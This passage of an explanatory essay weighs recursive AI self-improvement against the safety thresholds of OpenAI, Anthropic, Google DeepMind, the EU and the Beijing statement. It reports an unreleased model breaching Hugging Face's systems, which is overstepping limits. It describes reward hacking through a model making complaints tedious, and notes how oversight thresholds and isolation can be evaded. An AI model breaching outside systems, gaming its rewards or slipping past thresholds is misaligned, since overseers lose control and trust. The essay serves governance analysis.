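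| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | AI's recent progress in mathematics | New once AI can do the research |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman experts before 2029, more likely than not | The approach of fully automated AI research | New once AI can do the research |
| Erdil | About a 20% chance of the same | Too little evidence of a strong software loop | Depends on the strength of the feedback |

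### What would separate them

METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's rate of progress had roughly doubled in a year, mostly because of AI. This is evidence against the view that AI has no effect on AI research, but it is consistent with every view in the table. The rate can double once and then stay there if people still do the slowest part of the work. Another doubling in less than a year, without a large increase in computing power, would favour Patel and Kokotajlo's views, while a levelling off as AI does more and more of the research would favour Erdil's.

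Knowing where the improvements come from would also help. If models keep improving after companies stop buying new tasks from human experts, a nearly closed loop can go further than Erdil expects. Tests on unfamiliar games, or in professions that the companies didn't train for, would show whether progress in programming and mathematics carries over to other work.

Ord wants AI companies to report their generation times, because an explosion depends more on generations getting shorter than on a large gain in each one. He also warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion will or won't happen. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and the pattern continued, growth would keep accelerating but stay finite, even though the early figures look like the start of a curve that goes to infinity.

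Outsiders can't make most of these measurements. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) says the data needed to settle the question are inside the AI companies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks the companies to publish figures on how much their new algorithms help at different scales, since automated researchers with a fixed stock of computers could miss those that help only in large training runs. Davidson guesses this would have little effect on an intelligence explosion. METR saw some internal evidence at Anthropic, but Salvaggio reports that the company redacted the part METR had found most useful because it might help competitors.

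## What does the choice of line change in safety measures and rules?

People who write safety rules can't wait for forecasters to agree, and what they should restrict depends partly on what drives a system's improvement. If the system needs information from outside, limiting its data and its contact with the world will slow its improvement, but if it needs only computation, the rules have to limit its computing power.

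### Isolating a system

Yampolskiy had both theoretical and safety reasons for asking whether RSI could happen in an isolated system. He suggested that people might regulate the speed of RSI by controlling the system's access to external information. He noted that a human baby has suitable hardware from birth but needs decades of education to perform like an adult. If machines learned in the same way, people could regulate how fast they improved by controlling what they were taught.

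Under Mahoney's external-information test, by contrast, isolation can't slow a process that passes, because the process takes in no outside information. AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours from its own games, so cutting it off from the internet would have made no difference, but taking away half its chips would have roughly doubled the training time.

Since a sealed program can find proofs and strategies but not new facts, isolation would slow some kinds of progress much more than others. Suppose a company seals a system for a year with a million chips, a proof checker and a copy of the internet from the day before. The system might become much better at mathematics and programming. But it would have no information about that year's events, and any new battery it had designed would still be untested. Its copy of the internet would also include everything people had written there about computer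 security and about each other. A developer who wants to limit a system by limiting its information therefore has to leave material out before training begins.

Isolation is also hard to maintain if anyone uses the system. People have to read its results, and their replies give it information. A team that accepts or rejects 1,000 proposals a day gives the system up to 1,000 bits of information a day.

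Isolation is also meant to stop a system from doing damage outside, however RSI is defined. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then isolated its riskier research more tightly from the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Better isolation protects other people's computers, but only the pauses would slow a model that improves by working through its own exercises. Pachocki's essay likewise commits OpenAI to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which is a limit on computation.

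Chips and electricity are easier to count than information, but a fixed limit on computing power loosens as software improves. If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate it has, the same chips can do nine times as much after two years. To keep the effective limit constant, regulators would have to cut the permitted computing power by two thirds every year, and by more if AI sped up software research.

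Yampolskiy also hoped that people could program a system to improve itself up to a certain level of intelligence, then pause and wait for instructions. That would require a reliable way to tell when the system had reached that level.

### Who judges the successor?

A learner usually has to meet a standard that it can't change. A pupil can't alter the answer key, and a mouse can't alter an owl's eyesight. A system that meets Mahoney's second condition judges its successors by its own standard, and those successors then judge the next generation, so they can inherit an error in the standard and pass it on.

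Carpenters face the same problem when cutting a series of boards. If a carpenter measures every board with a tape and is typically off by a millimetre, the hundredth board is as accurate as the first. If the carpenter instead uses each board as the pattern for the next, the errors add up. Random errors of a millimetre either way leave the hundredth board about 10 millimetres off. If the width of the pencil line makes each board a millimetre longer than its pattern, the hundredth is 100 millimetres too long. It is still only a millimetre longer than the ninety-ninth, so comparing neighbouring boards would not reveal the problem.

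Yampolskiy expected something similar in self-improving software. Bugs that don't hurt performance are hard to detect, so they can accumulate over generations as mutations do in living things. Eventually they may cause the software to fail, or to misjudge the quality of its successors. This has already happened in a mild form in R-Zero, whose marking became less accurate in each round.

Adding another layer of checking only moves the problem up a level. Yampolskiy credits the AI researcher Hugo de Garis with pointing out that nothing above the system's top structures can judge whether a change to them was good. One remedy is to forbid changes to the goal and the verifier. Yampolskiy compares such fixed code to the stretches of DNA that stay the same across related species. A fixed verifier can't drift, but it can become obsolete as later versions of the system take on new kinds of tasks.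 Nobody, human or machine, has a solution to the problem of testing an intelligence greater than their own.

### Why a system can't fully vouch for its equal

Requiring proof of safety might prevent inherited errors. A system that acts only after proving that an action is safe may have to decide whether to hand over to a faster successor with the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's future actions in advance, because it can't predict what situations the successor will meet. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true.

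Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is an obstacle. It applies to any formal system that can handle ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" for any statement S, it can also prove S.

Suppose a system could prove that everything it proves is true. It could then prove "if I can prove that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2". By Löb's theorem, it could also prove that 1 = 2, so it would be inconsistent and its proofs would be worthless. A consistent system therefore can't give this guarantee for itself, or for a successor that it knows to reason from the same axioms.

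A system can give this guarantee for a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose the first system has ten extra axioms, each stating that the base axioms and the earlier extra ones form a sound system. It can approve a successor with nine extra axioms, which can approve one with eight, and so on. After ten generations no extra axioms are left, and the last system can't approve another like itself. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the "Löbian obstacle".

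Löb's theorem doesn't stop a system from proving particular facts about a successor, for example that a faster sorting program always gives the same output as the old one. Mathematicians work under a similar limit, since they can't prove from the standard axioms of mathematics that the axioms are consistent, but use them anyway. AI companies test their models instead of demanding proofs about them, so a bad test is a more immediate danger than this limit on proof.

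### An outside verifier can measure the wrong thing

An outside verifier keeps the standard from changing as the system changes, but the standard may still be wrong. OpenAI uses the term "reward hacking" for cases in which a model finds ways to earn high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome. For example, if an independent examiner scores a customer-service model by how few customers write back, the model can raise its score by solving their problems or by making it so tedious to complain that they give up.

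Testing more versions makes a flaw like this worse. Suppose one version in 100 has learned to discourage complaints and gets a perfect score, which no honest version can match. A version picked at random has a 1% chance of being a cheat, but if the company tests 500 versions and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance is over 99%. This is true even if the examiner is completely independent.

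Independence is most useful when several verifiers have different weaknesses. If two verifiers each miss 10% of bad successors, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If the second verifier is a copy of the first, it adds nothing. A model may likewise add little when it checks a successor trained on its own outputs.

### The wording of five rules

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches one of them, "High", if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security.

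A model reaches "Critical" if it is capable of RSI, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough: an agent that is a superhuman research scientist, or several months in which a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

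Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The existing categories were still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed a new model as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to release that model with stronger safeguards, so reaching Critical does not necessarily mean a lasting halt.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once covered both autonomy and speed. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), a March 2025 revision set one threshold for AI that can fully automate entry-level AI research and another for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and defined its AI research threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic lists version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, as current.

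In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. If λ in the growth equation is 0.5, for example, researchers would have to become four times as productive to double the pace of progress.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses both tests. One threshold applies when people have used a model to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. The other applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

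The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. When companies that sign it assess severe risks from their most advanced models, they must consider a list of abilities that includes self-improvement and the automation of AI research. However, the code leaves them to define their own risk levels. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to match its practices to the code and to Californian law. The Preparedness Framework is still the foundation.

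The Beijing red line comes from a legally nonbinding statement that scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao signed in March 2024. They wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The red line also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

### Three cases

Here are three ways AI might improve. In routine retraining, a company collects a million user ratings every month, and its engineers train the next version on them. In tool editing, a coding agent that keeps misreading large files writes itself a better file viewer and uses it from then on. In successor design, a team of AI agents chooses, runs and judges all the experiments for the next model, and people see only the finished product.

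The last row of the table treats Mahoney's test as if it were a rule.

| Rule and version | Main test | Routine retraining | Tool editing | Successor design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 (Critical) | Autonomy or speed | No | No, unless it produces one of the two signs | Yes, if the agents are superhuman researchers or progress is five times faster |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Speed | No | Only as part of an overall doubling | Yes, if AI doubles the pace of progress |
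| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Autonomy or speed | No | No, unless progress speeds up substantially | Yes, if the agents can replace any such team at similar cost |
| EU code, July 2025 | Abilities, with levels set by companies | Not as self-improvement | Yes, as an ability to assess | Yes, as an ability to assess |
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Autonomy | No, because people approve and run it | Yes, if nobody approves and helps with the change | Yes, unless people approve and help |
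| Mahoney's test | Information | No | Only if the agent needs no outside feedback | No, if the agents use new data from users or laboratories |

None of the rules treats routine retraining as self-improvement, which is sensible, because a rule that did would cover a large share of ordinary software. The Beijing wording comes close, because a spam filter that retrains itself every night without anyone's approval is literally improving itself, though the wording was not meant to cover such software.

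The company thresholds have the opposite weakness when an agent edits its own tools. They apply only once the effects are large, so the agent could make thousands of small changes to itself before reaching them. The Beijing wording applies from the first change, however trivial.

OpenAI's wording also leaves a gap when AI agents design their successors. Suppose the agents do all the research but are no better than good human researchers, and progress continues at its 2024 pace. This would be fully automated AI research, which is how OpenAI explains RSI, but it would show neither of the signs OpenAI uses to define the threshold. Google DeepMind's automation threshold would cover this case if the costs were similar to those of human researchers.

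### Autonomy, speed or information?

A threshold based on autonomy fits the worry that people will lose control, since a process that needs people stops when they stop working on it. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI includes among its main goals finding ways for people "to remain part of the self-improvement loop".

But a person can be part of the loop without controlling it. Someone who must approve 500 changes in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. A company could keep such a reviewer and stay below an autonomy threshold indefinitely. Autonomy is also hard to assess. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

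Speed matters whether or not people are involved. OpenAI says it set its Critical threshold because new abilities and risks could appear too quickly for its current oversight to identify and deal with them. A laboratory with many human staff could have that problem too. Anthropic seems to be giving speed more attention. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic's October roadmap treats the pace of research as a separate policy question, alongside safeguards for individual models.

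A speed threshold tends to be met late. If OpenAI's progress became five times faster than in 2024 and stayed there for three months, the company would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it met the threshold. A speed threshold also differs from the feedback test. A single jump to five times the old speed would meet OpenAI's wording even if progress never accelerated again, while a slow but accelerating loop would not meet it yet.

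Anthropic dealt with the delay by relying on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. But a threshold that depends on expectations is only as reliable as the forecaster's judgement.

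Outside reviewers may disagree with a company about whether its models have crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that companies with so much money at stake should not make these decisions themselves. It points out that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. It proposes a halt when AI can complete tasks that take a person two months, with 50% reliability on METR's measure, and that an independent body do the measuring. This threshold would replace a sign that appears after progress has sped up, and it might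 be reached before then. Measuring it would be expensive, because somebody has to find or create tasks that long and establish how much time people need for them.

None of the five rules uses Mahoney's information test as a threshold, and it would work poorly as one. It would cover AlphaZero but not a company run entirely by AI, and a developer could easily evade it by adding one new outside fact to each round of training.

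Information is more useful for deciding how to respond once a process has crossed some other threshold. A regulator could require a company to list what its system takes in from outside and what checks each new version. If the next model depends on fresh laboratory results, restricting access to the laboratory will slow its development. If it trains on problems that it sets and marks itself, the regulator has to look at computing power and the marking. A large company would find this list hard to compile, but its engineers would already record many of the entries, such as datasets and benchmarks.

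OpenAI has since proposed limits that don't depend on how a model improves. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't specify where that limit would be or who would check that companies respected it.

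OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it had to choose among eight equally likely options. This measure would count gains from self-training, new data and human research alike, but it would miss gains from changes to the model's tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine got much better at fixing bugs without any change to its language model, so the model's perplexity would have stayed the same.
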